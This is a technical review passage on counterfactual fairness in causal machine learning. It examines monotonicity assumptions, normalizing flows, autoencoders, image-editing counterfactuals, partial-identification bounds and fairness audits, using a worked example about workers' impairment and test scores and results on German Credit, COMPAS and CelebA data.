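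Tan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity*, try to do without a fixed direction. They have in mind physical systems where the same small disturbance can push an object in opposite directions depending on how a robot touches it. They require that the equations be bijective and that the relabelling between a model and every rival that fits the data not depend on the parents. Taken literally, this condition fails for every continuous variable with a parent, because we can always construct a bijective rival by reversing everyone's rank at some parent values and leaving ranks unchanged at others. The condition is useful only once a researcher has limited which rivals count, for example by requiring monotonicity.

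In simulations where the direction changed at a threshold, their network predicted twins with a mean squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.73 for a monotone method. But their counterexample shows that data with symmetric noise do not determine the direction. The improvement must therefore depend on something besides the fit to the data, such as the network's tendency to learn directions that change smoothly.

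### What monotonicity claims about people

Monotonicity means that, among workers with the same work history, anyone who outscores a colleague when both are at severity 2 would also outscore them if both were at severity 0. Impairment can lower some people's scores more than others', which an additive model would rule out, but it cannot change anyone's rank.

That could easily be false. Suppose a test has a practical and a written part, and a hand injury halves the practical score. Without the injury, Ana would get 4 on the practical part and 0 on the written part, and Ben would get 1 and 2, so Ana leads by 4 to 3. With the injury, Ben leads by 2.5 to 2. The total depends on two skills, and no single noise term can represent both. The employer has each person's total at only one severity of injury, so it could never see the reversal in its records.

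The assumption is easier to defend when the mechanism is understood. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues apply their method to video streaming, where the noise is the capacity of the network connection. A faster connection gives a faster download at any video quality, so ranks are preserved. They tested the method in a simulator that supplied the true answers, with video quality chosen at random, and its squared error was about 4 per cent of a standard approach's. An employer has much less reason to believe that a single underlying quantity lies behind a test score.

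A perfect fit to the data is not evidence that the true model is monotone. Javaloy and colleagues show that any causal model without loops can be rewritten in triangular monotone form by replacing each equation with the quantiles of the variable given its causes. This preserves the distribution of the data but can change the twins. If the truth is X = −U when S = 1, the rewritten model has X = U, and a network trained on unlimited data would return a twin of 1.5 instead of −1.5. The recovery theorem is still correct, but it recovers the noise of the rewritten model. Ranks calculated from data are thus one of the mathematical constructs that Silva warns against mistaking for real causes.

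### Several features at once

Monotonicity has no unique extension to several features whose internal order is unknown. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove this with a rotation. Suppose a set of features depends on two independent standard Gaussian noise terms. Rotating the pair by any angle leaves its joint distribution unchanged. A modeller can therefore rotate the noise for some values of the parents and not for others, which changes the counterfactual twins without changing the distribution of the data.

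Knowing the causal order of the features would rule out such rotations, given monotone equations. Without it, methods that sound equally reasonable disagree. Suppose the employer records the practical and written scores separately, standardised within each level of severity, for people with the same work history. The two scores are Gaussian and uncorrelated among people with severity 2, but have a correlation of 0.6 among people with severity 0. Consider someone with severity 2 who scores 1 on both parts:

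| Method | Twin's practical score | Twin's written score |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone map, practical score first | 1 | 1.4 |
| Monotone map, written score first | 1.4 | 1 |
| Optimal transport | 1.26 | 1.26 |

All three methods exactly reproduce the distribution at severity 0. If the first row is correct and the employer uses the order in the second row, the recovered noise for the practical score is 1 for the person but 0.2 for the true twin, so a predictor built on that noise would be unfair.

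In *An Optimal Transport-Based Generative Model for Bayesian Posterior Sampling* (2025), swapping the coordinates of a banana-shaped distribution produced drastically different triangular maps, though both came close to the target distribution. Order may also matter in the German loan data. Javaloy and colleagues grouped the seven features into four blocks and did not specify an order within each block. Their network still has to process the features in some order, and the twins could depend on that order.

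Optimal transport treats all the features together, so the modeller doesn't have to choose an order for them. According to *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference*, a version of it extends monotonicity to images and identifies their twins, but only if the modeller imposes the condition during training. Instead of assuming an order, this approach assumes that each twin is the nearest match in a certain sense. The table shows that the choice between these assumptions matters.

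### What causes of the sensitive attribute add

If S has causes that also affect other features, the employer must invert the equations for those features given both S and those causes. For example, matching by rank finds the worker's true twin only if the matching is done among people with the same P.

The employer therefore needs data on more combinations of S and P. When S is a root attribute and the sample is unselected, every value of S occurs with every value of P. But when P causes S, some combinations may never occur. There may then be no value of U_S that produces the twin, as an earlier section showed. Another problem is that nobody knows how the twin would score.

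Suppose U_S is never below −1.5. A colleague with P = 4 then has a severity of at least 0.5, so the data contain no one with P = 4 and S = 0. The equation X = 2P − S + U_X gives a colleague with P = 4, S = 2 and U_X = 2 a score of 8, and gives their twin with S = 0 a score of 10. Another equation could add 5 points whenever S is more than 1.5 below 0.5P, which would give the twin 15. Both equations increase with U_X and fit the data perfectly.

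Monotonicity does not resolve this. An experiment could in principle, because treating the impairments of workers with P = 4 would show their average score at S = 0. The employer could also assume that the equation is linear and extrapolate.

A cause of S can also help identify the twins. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that a recorded variable can identify bijective equations without monotonicity, even for several features at once. The variable must account for all the dependence between S and the noise, and must change the distribution of the noise strongly enough. The theorem also requires some technical smoothness conditions.

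Suppose the employer knows that exposure and U_X combine into a single quantity, V = 2P + U_X, and that the score depends only on V and S. We can then treat V as the noise and P as the recorded variable. A rival model that relabelled V at S = 0 would have to preserve the distribution of V at every value of P. Reversing the ranks around 4 would do so among people with P = 2, where V averages 4, but not among people with P = 0, where V averages 0. Across the full range of P, only leaving V unchanged preserves every distribution, so the twin is identified.

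The argument assumes that exposure does not change the effect of S, so it fails if experienced workers learn to compensate for an impairment. One test of the theorem used a drawing task, in which the noise was the two axes of an ellipse and the aim was to draw the whole curve from one point. The proposed method had an average error of 1 per cent, while networks that ignored the causal structure had errors above 6,500 per cent.

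### Bounds instead of a single twin

An employer who accepts none of these assumptions can still calculate a range. Suppose again that the file records only whether an applicant scored at least 3. Among people with P = 2, 84 per cent would fail at severity 2, and 84 per cent would pass at severity 0, that is, without an impairment. These shares add up to 168 per cent, so at least 68 per cent of people must do both. Of those who fail at severity 2, between 81 and 100 per cent would therefore have passed without an impairment. Of those who pass at severity 2, the share could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent.

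Monotonicity narrows these ranges to 81 and 100 per cent. This assumption adds little to what the data show about people who failed, but the answer for people who passed depends entirely on it.

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* calculates such ranges for larger models in which every recorded variable is categorical. Its authors, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, show that a hidden variable then needs only a limited number of states to represent both the data and the fairness measure. With four yes-or-no variables, 17 states are enough. Their procedure works as follows:

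1. Use an algorithm and expert knowledge to find the causal graphs that are compatible with the data.
2. For each graph, repeatedly draw hidden states, their frequencies and structural equations that fit the records.
3. Calculate the fairness measure for each draw, after discarding the early rounds.
4. Report the interval that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

In a simulation with 50,000 records, the intervals contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects. The researchers then applied the method to COMPAS, the recidivism tool, and counted scores above 5 as high. The table gives the estimated change in the probability of a high score, following the definition of counterfactual fairness by Kusner and colleagues:

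| Change | Earlier offences | Current charge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman to man | Two or fewer | Misdemeanour | 0.08 to 0.47 |
| Woman to man | Two or fewer | Felony | −0.06 to 0.31 |
| Woman to man | More than two | Misdemeanour | −0.36 to 0.07 |
| Woman to man | More than two | Felony | −0.41 to −0.02 |
| Under 30 to over 30 | More than two | Misdemeanour | 0.03 to 0.37 |
| Under 30 to over 30 | More than two | Felony | 0.01 to 0.25 |

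For two of the four groups of women, the interval includes zero, so the sign of the effect is uncertain. For young defendants with two or fewer earlier offences, the sampling did not converge and the paper gives no interval.

The effect of race is exactly zero, but only because the chosen graph has no causal path from race to the score. Anyone who believes that race affects a person's criminal record, for example through policing, would reject that graph. In the same analysis, the spurious effect of race was between 0.23 and 0.28.

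These intervals depend on the prior, the starting assumption about which models are likely, because it affects the share of draws each model receives when the data cannot separate them. More data will not remove that influence, so a 95 per cent interval can exclude the truth even with unlimited records. The intervals are therefore not worst-case limits, but the researchers suggest approximating those limits with the smallest and largest sampled values. The interval widths reflect uncertainty about hidden common causes, which the graphs allow, as well as the unknown pairing of potential outcomes.

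The method requires categories, but test scores are usually continuous. For continuous data, Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman propose training one model, then training a second to fit the data equally well while producing twins as different as possible from the first model's. When theory guaranteed a unique answer, the second model's fit worsened as soon as its twins began to differ. In an example with two noise terms, the two models' twins came to differ by as much as a person typically differs from their twin before the fit worsened.

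A large disagreement of this kind proves that the data do not determine the twins. A small disagreement is weaker evidence that they do, because the second network may have failed to find the rival model that disagrees most.

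## Learning invertible maps in practice

A regression is enough in the worker's case because all the equations are linear. If an impairment took off more points at higher severities, or fewer points among experienced workers, the employer would need a more flexible model. A normalizing flow is a neural network that computes an invertible function, so it can learn curved relationships and still return one noise value for each variable. Javaloy and colleagues built one for causal models in 2023. If the equations are monotone and the flow fits the data perfectly, it recovers each noise term up to a harmless relabelling, for the reasons given in the previous section. In practice, flows are trained on limited data and never fit perfectly.

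### How a flow learns

The network T turns a record v into noise values T(v). Its developer chooses the noise distribution in advance, usually independent standard Gaussians. The change-of-variables formula then gives the log density that the model assigns to the record:

log p(v) = log p_U(T(v)) + log |det J(v)|

Here p_U is the density of the noise, and J(v) is the matrix of derivatives of the noise values with respect to the features. Its determinant measures how much T stretches or shrinks the space around v. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the average of log p(v) over all records.

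For the worker's model, the right map to standard Gaussian noise is T(p, s, x) = (p/2, s − 0.5p, x − 2p + s). It turns the record (2, 2, 4) into (1, 1, 2), which has a log density of −5.76. The map halves P, so its Jacobian determinant is ½. The log of the determinant adds −0.69, which gives the record a log-likelihood of −6.45. Without the determinant term, the network could get the highest score by sending every record to (0, 0, 0).

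Training also discourages the mistake of computing the score's noise from S alone. The residual X − S has variance 9, whereas U_X has variance 1, so ignoring P at this step would lower the flow's average log density by about 1.1. This helps only if the employer recorded P.

Causal flows consist of autoregressive layers, which process the variables in causal order. For each variable, a layer uses the earlier variables to compute the parameters of a strictly increasing function, then applies that function to the variable. In the simplest version, the function subtracts a mean and divides by a spread. For the worker's score, the layer would use P = 2 and S = 2 to compute a mean of 2 and a spread of 1, then return (4 − 2)/1 = 2.

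This design makes J triangular, so its determinant is the product of the increasing functions' slopes. The design also makes the layer easy to invert, one variable at a time. In tests by Javaloy and colleagues, flexible curves worked better than functions that can only shift and rescale the noise.

### Masks and false links

The network must learn which earlier variables to ignore if the modeller knows only the causal order, but if the modeller knows the whole graph, a mask can fix the weights from non-parents at zero. Suppose the employer's file includes the trade certificate, which depends only on work history. A mask would stop the network from using S to compute the certificate's noise. Without the mask, the network could learn a small false effect of impairment from a chance correlation in the records, and the worker's twin might then lose or gain a certificate.

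Masks do not always prevent false links when a network has several layers. Javaloy and colleagues use a chain to explain the problem:

x₁ = u₁

x₂ = 2x₁ + u₂

x₃ = 3x₂ + u₃

The correct noise for the third variable is u₃ = x₃ − 3x₂, which does not involve x₁. Suppose a first layer computes z₁ = x₁, z₂ = x₂ − x₁ and z₃ = x₃ − x₂, and a second returns z₁, z₂ − z₁ and z₃ − 2z₂. Each layer satisfies the mask, since it links each variable only to itself and its parent, but the last output is x₃ − 3x₂ + 2x₁. If x₁ were the sensitive attribute, raising x₁ by 1 should raise x₃ by 6, but this network would raise x₃ by only 4.

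Compressing the layers is a problem in the opposite direction, from noise to data. Substituting the equations into one another gives x₃ = 6u₁ + 3u₂ + u₃, so a single layer would need a direct link from u₁ to x₃. A masked network that generates data from noise therefore needs at least as many layers as the longest of the shortest causal paths between variables. On a chain of four variables, such networks could not reproduce the model with fewer than three layers.

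A single masked layer that runs from data to noise avoids both problems. It needs only each variable and its parents, and it passes on indirect effects in reverse because it must generate x₂ before x₃. This design was the most accurate on the four-variable chain, and the researchers used it in their later experiments.

### The German loan experiment

Javaloy and colleagues then tested their flow on the German Credit data, which describe 1,000 loan applicants. They took the causal graph from Chiappa and Gillam, which groups seven features into four blocks: sex; age; credit amount and repayment history; and checking account, savings and housing. Sex was the sensitive attribute and a root of the graph, with no link to age.

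The researchers trained the flow on the features and then trained classifiers to predict credit risk. The classifiers used either all the features, all except sex, only those that are not descendants of sex, or all the recovered noise except that of sex. Each kind came in two versions, a logistic regression and a support vector machine (SVM):

| Inputs | Accuracy, logistic | Unfairness, logistic | Accuracy, SVM | Unfairness, SVM |
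|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 67.00% | 5.84 | 69.50% | 6.65 |
| All except sex | 66.75% | 2.81 | 71.00% | 2.78 |
| Non-descendants of sex | 54.75% | 0 | 59.25% | 0 |
| Noise, except that of sex | 66.50% | 0 | 69.75% | 0 |

Using the noise recovered almost all the accuracy that the strictest classifier lost. But 700 of the 1,000 applicants were good risks, so a rule that called everybody a good risk would be about 70 per cent accurate. Each test set held about 100 people, so a difference of one percentage point is about one applicant.

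The paper's unfairness formula averages the difference between each applicant's predictions as one sex and as the other. Positive and negative differences can cancel, so the scores for the first two rows may be too low. The zeros in the last two rows follow from the design.

A flow from 2024 extended the method by representing the causal model as a sequence of steps, which keeps the flow causally consistent even with several layers. On the German data, it reduced individual unfairness from 9 per cent to zero, while accuracy rose from 73 to 75.8 per cent. Removing information cannot improve the best possible predictor, so the gain in accuracy must come from how the classifiers learn from a small sample.

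In 2025, *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* used causal flows to study loan terms, such as the amount, duration and interest rate. Earlier analyses had often treated these terms as characteristics of the applicant, although the lender sets them. The framework compares the terms an applicant received with those they would have received if their sex were different. It can also isolate the direct effect of sex on the terms by holding the applicant's other characteristics fixed. The paper applied the framework to four lending data sets, assuming that all sensitive attributes are independent roots.

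The sensitive attribute has no parents in either the German graph or this lending graph. Flows have been accurate in simulations that intervene on variables with parents, but those simulations involved no fairness task. The employer's problem is therefore harder than the published fairness tests, and scores on those tests don't measure the added difficulty.

### Passes, fails and random fractions

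A flow needs continuous data, so Javaloy and colleagues add a random fraction to each discrete value. The effect on twins is clearest when an employer records only whether applicants scored at least 3, with 0 for a fail and 1 for a pass.

Among people with P = 2, 84 per cent fail at severity 2 and 16 per cent at severity 0. Suppose someone with severity 2 fails and draws a fraction of 0.5. The flow ranks this person at the 42nd percentile (0.5 × 84), which is above 16, so the twin with no impairment passes. With a fraction of 0.1, the rank would be 8.4 and the twin would fail. Over many draws the twin passes 81 per cent of the time, the same probability that abduction gave earlier. Each fraction is thus one random draw from the abduction distribution, and averaging over many draws would prevent identical applicants from getting different predictions by luck.

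The fractions also make exact fairness look easier than it is. When the flow generates a twin, it includes a fraction from which the person's own noise can be recovered. A twin's real file would record only "pass" or "fail", so the employer would have to draw a new fraction. For applicants who fail at severity 2, the recovered value of U_X averages −0.29, but it would average −0.05 if recovered from their twins' files. A predictor that uses this value can therefore get a perfect score in the flow's audit and still treat people and their twins slightly differently.

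Unordered categories cause another difficulty, because a monotone map needs an order. Suppose that 60 per cent of men own their home, 30 per cent rent and 10 per cent live rent-free, and that the shares for women are 40, 50 and 10 per cent. If the codes run from owning to renting to living rent-free, a man who lives rent-free has a female twin who does too. If the last two categories are swapped, his twin rents. Neither order is more natural. The housing variable in the German data has this problem.

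### Features in blocks

When a modeller doesn't know how some features affect one another, Javaloy and colleagues group them into a block. The network processes the features within a block in an arbitrary order, and any arrow from a member of one block to a member of another becomes a set of arrows from every member of the first to every member of the second. The researchers state a theorem that a block's recovered noise is an invertible transformation of its true noise. If so, a predictor built on the recovered noise would still be fair.

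The test with a practical and a written part is a counterexample. The two scores were uncorrelated at severity 2 and had a correlation of 0.6 at severity 0. If the practical score truly comes first but the network starts with the written one, it returns the true noise at severity 2 and a rotated version at severity 0. The transformation therefore depends on severity, which lies outside the block. The proof assumes that switching orders involves only the noise inside the block, which is false in general.

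The German classifier may have the same defect. If the relationship between savings and housing differs between men and women, the classifier's supposedly fair inputs could change with sex. An audit with the same flow would still report zero unfairness, because the flow would generate the counterfactual twins using the same wrong order.

Blocks are even less useful when the attribute's causes are uncertain. An employer who did not know whether hazardous work causes impairment or the reverse would have to put P and S in one block. The theory then covers only interventions on the whole block, so the employer could not change S while keeping P fixed. Knowing when the exposure and the injury occurred would solve this better than using a larger network.

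### Errors that grow, and fits that mislead

A flow generates a twin by computing the descendants of S one after another, so an error in one affects the next. If every effect along a path of five arrows is 10 per cent too strong, the total effect is 61 per cent too strong. Training a single network for all the variables does not stop errors from compounding, though it may make each error smaller.

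*VACA* (2021), which introduced the graph-based autoencoder discussed earlier, suggests that a rival method, which trains a separate network for each variable, performs poorly because errors build up along causal paths. On a synthetic version of the Adult census data, the rival's squared error for counterfactuals was 0.40, compared with 0.05 for VACA. But on a linear graph where no path has more than one arrow, the rival's error was 0.87, compared with 0.10 for VACA. Errors cannot build up along a path that short, so the poor results must also have another cause.

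A close fit to the data does not guarantee accurate twins either. In the synthetic Adult test, VACA matched the data distribution about seven times as closely as CAREFL, the earlier flow, yet its squared error for counterfactuals was more than four times as large. Javaloy and colleagues found similar mismatches between flows. The misfit in the table is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the fitted distribution is from the true one:

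| Synthetic model | Method | Misfit | Counterfactual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of five variables, linear | Causal flow | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| | CAREFL | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Three variables, nonlinear | Causal flow | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| | CAREFL | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| | VACA | 7.71 | 4.19 |
| Three variables, linear | Causal flow | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| | CAREFL | 0.00 | 0.14 |

On the chain, CAREFL fitted the data at least as well as the causal flow, but its counterfactual error was almost six times as large. The researchers attribute such gaps to false links, since the best CAREFL networks usually had several layers. However, CAREFL was more accurate than the causal flow on the linear model with three variables, so causal consistency did not always reduce the error.

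### Few comparable workers

Causes of S make this kind of hidden error more likely. In a file of 1,000 workers, about 67 would have an exposure above 3. About 33 of them would have a below-average impairment if the impairment dated from birth, but here only about 2 would, so a flexible network would have to extrapolate to find the twins of the most exposed workers.

A linear model can extrapolate more safely, but it can also get the effect of S wrong if S varies little among people with the same work history. If hazardous work explained nearly all of the impairment, leaving U_S a variance of only 0.01, a model could put the effect of impairment on the score at −0.5 instead of −1 and compensate by lowering the coefficient of P from 2 to 1.75. Its average log density would fall by only 0.001, which would appear as a misfit of 0.00 in the table above. Yet reducing a worker's severity by 2 would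 raise the predicted score by 1 point instead of 2. With the usual variance of 1, the same mistake would lower the average log density by 0.125 and be easy to notice.

In two illustrations, Javaloy and colleagues set a variable that has causes to the 25th or 75th percentile of its overall distribution. Such a value may still be rare among people who share particular values of those causes. The employer should therefore check how many workers with similar histories have the severity in question, and decline to compute a twin if almost none do.

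### Autoencoders

Variational autoencoders do not require an exact inverse. An encoder turns a record into a distribution over hidden variables, and a decoder turns hidden values back into a record. Several hidden values may produce the same record. Training maximises a lower bound on the log density, which is easier to compute for these models than the log density itself.

In 2020, Kim and colleagues used an autoencoder for counterfactual fairness that separated the hidden variables into a group independent of the sensitive attribute S and a group correlated with S but not affected by it. For the worker, U_X would belong in the first group and U_P in the second. This suits an attribute with causes better than a penalty that makes all the hidden variables independent of S, though correlation alone cannot show which variables S affects.

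The network structure can impose some causal restrictions. In *VACA*, the encoder has no hidden layers, so it infers each variable's noise only from that variable and its parents. The decoder needs enough layers to distinguish direct from indirect effects. Features with unknown relationships share one hidden variable. This avoids choosing an order among them but does not make their twins identifiable.

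On the German data, VACA's approximate inverse left some unfairness. An SVM that used all the hidden variables except the one for sex had an unfairness score of 0.51, compared with 14.01 for an SVM that used all the features. An SVM that used only features that sex does not affect should have scored zero but scored 0.14, which must come from the autoencoder's errors in generating twins.

### Photographs and scans

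With images, the exogenous noise includes everything that the recorded attributes leave out, such as the shape of a face or the settings of a scanner. Researchers have used autoencoders, diffusion models and flow-matching models to recover it. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from an image step by step. A flow-matching model learns the velocity that carries an image x towards a random noise pattern ε along the straight line (1 − t)x + tε, with t between 0 and 1. Running the model from t = 1 to t = 0 generates an image.

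The usual way to make a twin is to run the model from the photograph to noise using the person's actual attributes, then from that noise back to an image using the counterfactual attributes. This round trip is invertible in theory, but a computer takes a limited number of steps in each direction, and the resulting errors do not cancel. Ready-made image generators also lack the optimal-transport training that *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) requires for identifying image twins.

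*Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* replaces the round trip with a direct edit. It works as follows:

1. Read the attributes from the image, and use an ordinary causal model to compute the counterfactual attributes.
2. Blend the image with random noise, and compute the model's velocity under the actual and the counterfactual attributes.
3. Move the image by the difference between the two velocities, averaged over several noise patterns.
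4. Repeat the last two steps until the edit is complete.

The method still recovers the noise of the attributes in the first step and skips this only for the image. If the requested attributes equal the actual ones, the two velocities are identical and the image does not change.

The researchers compared the round trip and the direct edit on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, using the same ready-made image generator. Success in the table is the F1 score of a classifier that looks for the requested attribute, with 1 as the best value. Change is a perceptual distance between the original and the edited photograph:

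| Attribute changed | Success, round trip | Success, direct edit | Change, round trip | Change, direct edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youth | 0.856 | 0.866 | 0.369 | 0.078 |
| Sex | 0.937 | 0.927 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| Absence of a beard | 0.522 | 0.215 | 0.351 | 0.055 |
| Baldness | 0.405 | 0.039 | 0.397 | 0.049 |

For youth and sex, the direct edit succeeded about as often and altered the photograph much less. It almost always failed to change baldness, so the small distance in the last row is not evidence of a better edit. With a smaller model that the researchers trained themselves, the direct edit was more successful for all four attributes given equal computing time. That model often produced similar faces whatever photograph it started from, a fault that neither measure detects.

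On brain scans, the researchers increased the volume of the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities that enlarge as brain tissue is lost. The round trip delivered 82.1 per cent of the requested increase, compared with 46.8 per cent for the direct edit. However, the round trip gave unstable results for 15 of 273 images, while the direct edit gave none. When the researchers increased the volume and then returned it to its original value, the perceptual distance from the original scan was 0.43 for the round trip and 0.05 for the direct edit.

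In a fairness audit, if an edit makes less than half of the requested change, a classifier that responds in proportion to the change will appear less than half as unfair as it is. If the edit also alters unrelated parts of the image, a fair classifier may seem unfair. Neither method is therefore clearly better for an audit.

The experiments included attributes with causes. In the CelebA graph, youth and sex affect both beards and baldness, and in the brain model, age and brain volume affect ventricular volume. But the protected characteristics, age and sex, had no causes in the graphs, and the researchers tested the quality of the edits rather than the fairness of a predictor.

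### Learning a distance from labelled pairs

Ehyaei and colleagues learn the causal fair metric from labelled pairs of people instead of estimating the equations, but the learned metric was less accurate when the labels were less detailed.

In the worker example, such labels would contain the same information as the missing equation. Suppose an expert certifies that the records (2, 2, 4) and (2, 0, 6) belong to twins. In a linear model, this one pair shows that two points of impairment lower the test score by two points, which is all the employer needs to compute X + S. If the effect is curved or depends on work history, the employer needs labels for many combinations of P and S.

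A file of 1,000 people contains 499,500 pairs, so experts could label only a sample, but their mistakes would matter more than the number of labels. An expert who thought fairness meant treating matching files alike might label (2, 2, 4) and (2, 0, 4) as twins. The learned distance would then treat impairment as having no effect on the score, and the unfair predictor Ŷ = X would pass. Labels help if experts know something about individual cases that the file omits, but they don't remove the need for causal knowledge.

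### Measuring fairness without observed twins

No real data set contains the score that the same worker would have had with a different impairment. Researchers can test a predictor's accuracy on held-out records, but to test its counterfactual fairness they must generate the counterfactual records, either from the model that produced the fair inputs or from another model that they assume to be true.

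The choice of causal model can change the result of a fairness audit. For SVMs on the German data, deleting sex reduced measured unfairness by 58 per cent with the causal flow but only 5 per cent with VACA. Part of the difference may come from the formulas for unfairness, since VACA's uses absolute differences, which cannot cancel out. Because nobody knows the true process behind the data, *VACA* evaluates its audit only by checking whether it ranks the classifiers in the expected order. This is a weak test because the classifier expected to rank as fairest is fair by design.

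Fairness scores computed from an assumed causal model show how well a method agrees with that model, even if a paper calls the model "ground truth". Kusner and colleagues openly assumed that their law-school model was true in order to simulate students. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (2023) calls its causal models of the law-school and Adult data ground truth and uses them to generate the twins for its fairness scores. The paper also uses synthetic data, for which it specifies one true and two incorrect causal models. This synthetic test is more informative, because a researcher can give a method the wrong model and measure the resulting unfairness with the right one.

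An audit's result also depends on how it counts differences. Valério and colleagues report two switch rates: the share of rejected people whose twins are accepted, and the share of accepted people whose twins are rejected. Suppose a lender would accept 10 applicants it had rejected, and reject 10 it had accepted, if their sex were different. The average signed difference would be zero, but both switch rates would be positive.

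Researchers can also test an audit by adding a known bias to a predictor. In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) did this with classifiers that detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. For each X-ray they generated 16 versions, one for each combination of two sexes and eight ages. They then made the classifiers increasingly biased, for instance by raising the predicted risk for female patients or by removing selected records from the training data.

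A working audit's score should worsen at each of the nine increases in bias. On average, the ordinary prediction error rose at 6.3 of the nine steps, and the error averaged over the generated versions rose at 8.7. The generated X-rays therefore helped detect changes in bias, but this does not establish that they showed how the same patient's X-ray would look if the patient's age or sex were different.

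Ibrahim and colleagues tested the classifier without added bias on X-rays from another source. Its decisions on the original and a generated version differed 14 per cent of the time. The classifier may have relied on age and sex, or the generator may have altered signs of disease as well as age and sex. The researchers acknowledge that their measures depend on the generator's realism and causal validity, and recommend checking the generator separately.
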